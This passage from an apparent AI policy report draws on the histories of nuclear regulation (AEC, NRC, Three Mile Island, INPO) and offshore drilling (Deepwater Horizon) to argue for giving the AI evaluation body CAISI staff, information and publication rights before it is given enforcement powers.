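The argument that a regulator should have no conflicting duties has the longest history. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC tried to manage this conflict internally, and in 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the managers of its other programmes.

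The conflict still affected what the public learned. In the mid-1960s the AEC updated an earlier study of how bad a reactor accident could be, got worse results, and did not release them until 1973. At its 1972 hearings on emergency cooling systems, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. J. Samuel Walker, long the official historian of nuclear regulation, describes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) regulators who took safety seriously inside an agency that put the growth of the industry first.

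In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion and research to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC had no nuclear programme of its own to defend, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and habits.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's old promotional attitude survived at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety as it was then organized. A valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, as one later did at Three Mile Island. Engineers had raised the danger, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Five years after Congress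 split up the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC still had trouble acting on information it already had.

Safety improved substantially in the following decades, and unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer. The NRC stationed more inspectors permanently at the plants. The utilities also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and ranks them in front of the companies' chief executives. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the Institute with much of the improvement and argues that it worked because each company knew another's accident could ruin them all.

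Rees also found that the institute needed the NRC's backing. The institute had criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the institute's criticism then helped force the company's leaders out. The institute is the best historical case for a self-regulatory organization in AI, because AI companies, like nuclear operators, share the blame for each other's accidents. But its reliance on the NRC is a reason to expect little from the September accord, which no regulator backs.

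Critics of the NRC now argue that the separation went too far, because a regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity has reason to delay. US utilities ordered few reactors after the mid-1970s, but slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs explain much of that, and orders had begun to collapse before Three Mile Island. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. This restored a small part of the duty to promote the industry that Congress had removed fifty years earlier.

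### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency to be broken up. By October 2011 three offices had replaced it, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

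The national commission that investigated the spill blamed the agency's pursuit of revenue and its lack of funding and skill. The agency had roughly 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and its engineers had not kept up with deepwater drilling. Congress then let the new bureaus pay engineers more, and the department hired more inspectors. In October 2010 the department made safety management plans compulsory, after the agency had relied mainly on voluntary ones for nearly two decades.

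Other weaknesses remained. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau was still using investigation policies from before the spill and that its reorganisation had not fixed long-standing problems with enforcement. A stricter rule on well control came out that year, but the next administration relaxed parts of it in 2019. All three offices still answered to the interior secretary, and so to a president who might want more drilling.

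Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) tests the idea behind such break-ups. It compares performance ratings across US agencies and finds that those combining regulation with other work did score worse on average. But at the Minerals Management Service, revenue collectors and offshore staff already worked in separate divisions, and the pressure to approve drilling quickly came largely from presidents and members of Congress who wanted more oil. Carrigan therefore doubts that separating functions would have prevented the disaster, and warns that separation can make related tasks harder to coordinate.

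The government reorganized both agencies while also changing their rules, budgets and staff, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new structure. But the safety bureau's continuing problems suggest that moving an office without changing how it investigates achieves little. CAISI is the industry's main contact in a department whose job is to promote business. That position resembles the AEC's closely enough to worry about, especially now that CAISI cannot publish its assessments of models. Moving it elsewhere would help only if the law also gave it the right to publish.

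### Staff and information first, powers later

Some proposals would put off choosing a final design. Bullock argues that AI may need serious regulation within a few years, that only the federal government could carry it out, and that nobody can build the necessary expertise in days or months. Bullock concludes that the government should start hiring and gathering information now, even if Congress cannot yet agree on what the staff should be able to forbid. The Fable episode supports this, because officials who were caught by surprise used export controls that Congress never designed for AI.

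Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar position based on the state of the science. They propose that the new body certify a company's testing and monitoring processes before it tries to certify individual models. The body would state that its early findings were provisional and improve its methods over time.

Congress could establish CAISI in statute, fund it and let it pay higher salaries. It could require developers to give CAISI access to their models and report incidents, including those that occur inside the lab, and protect CAISI's right to publish. It could then set a date for deciding whether CAISI should be able to fine companies or refuse releases. By then, Congress would have several years of incident reports and would know whether evaluators could reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

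Companies might object that an agency with staff and data will always ask for more power. Safety advocates worry that the second decision will never come. The offshore industry's voluntary safety plans became mandatory only after 11 people died, and California's DMV waited eight years to require reports on stalled robotaxis. An agency that can learn of a danger but not act on it is also a poor protection if the danger arrives before the second decision.

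A narrow emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would deal with part of that last problem. It would need a short time limit and a quick appeal, so that officials could stop a model for weeks while they gathered evidence but could not block a company indefinitely without proving their case. Congress may take years to agree on such a power, but it already votes on CAISI's budget every year. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could therefore fund more evaluators before deciding what kind of regulator they should work for.
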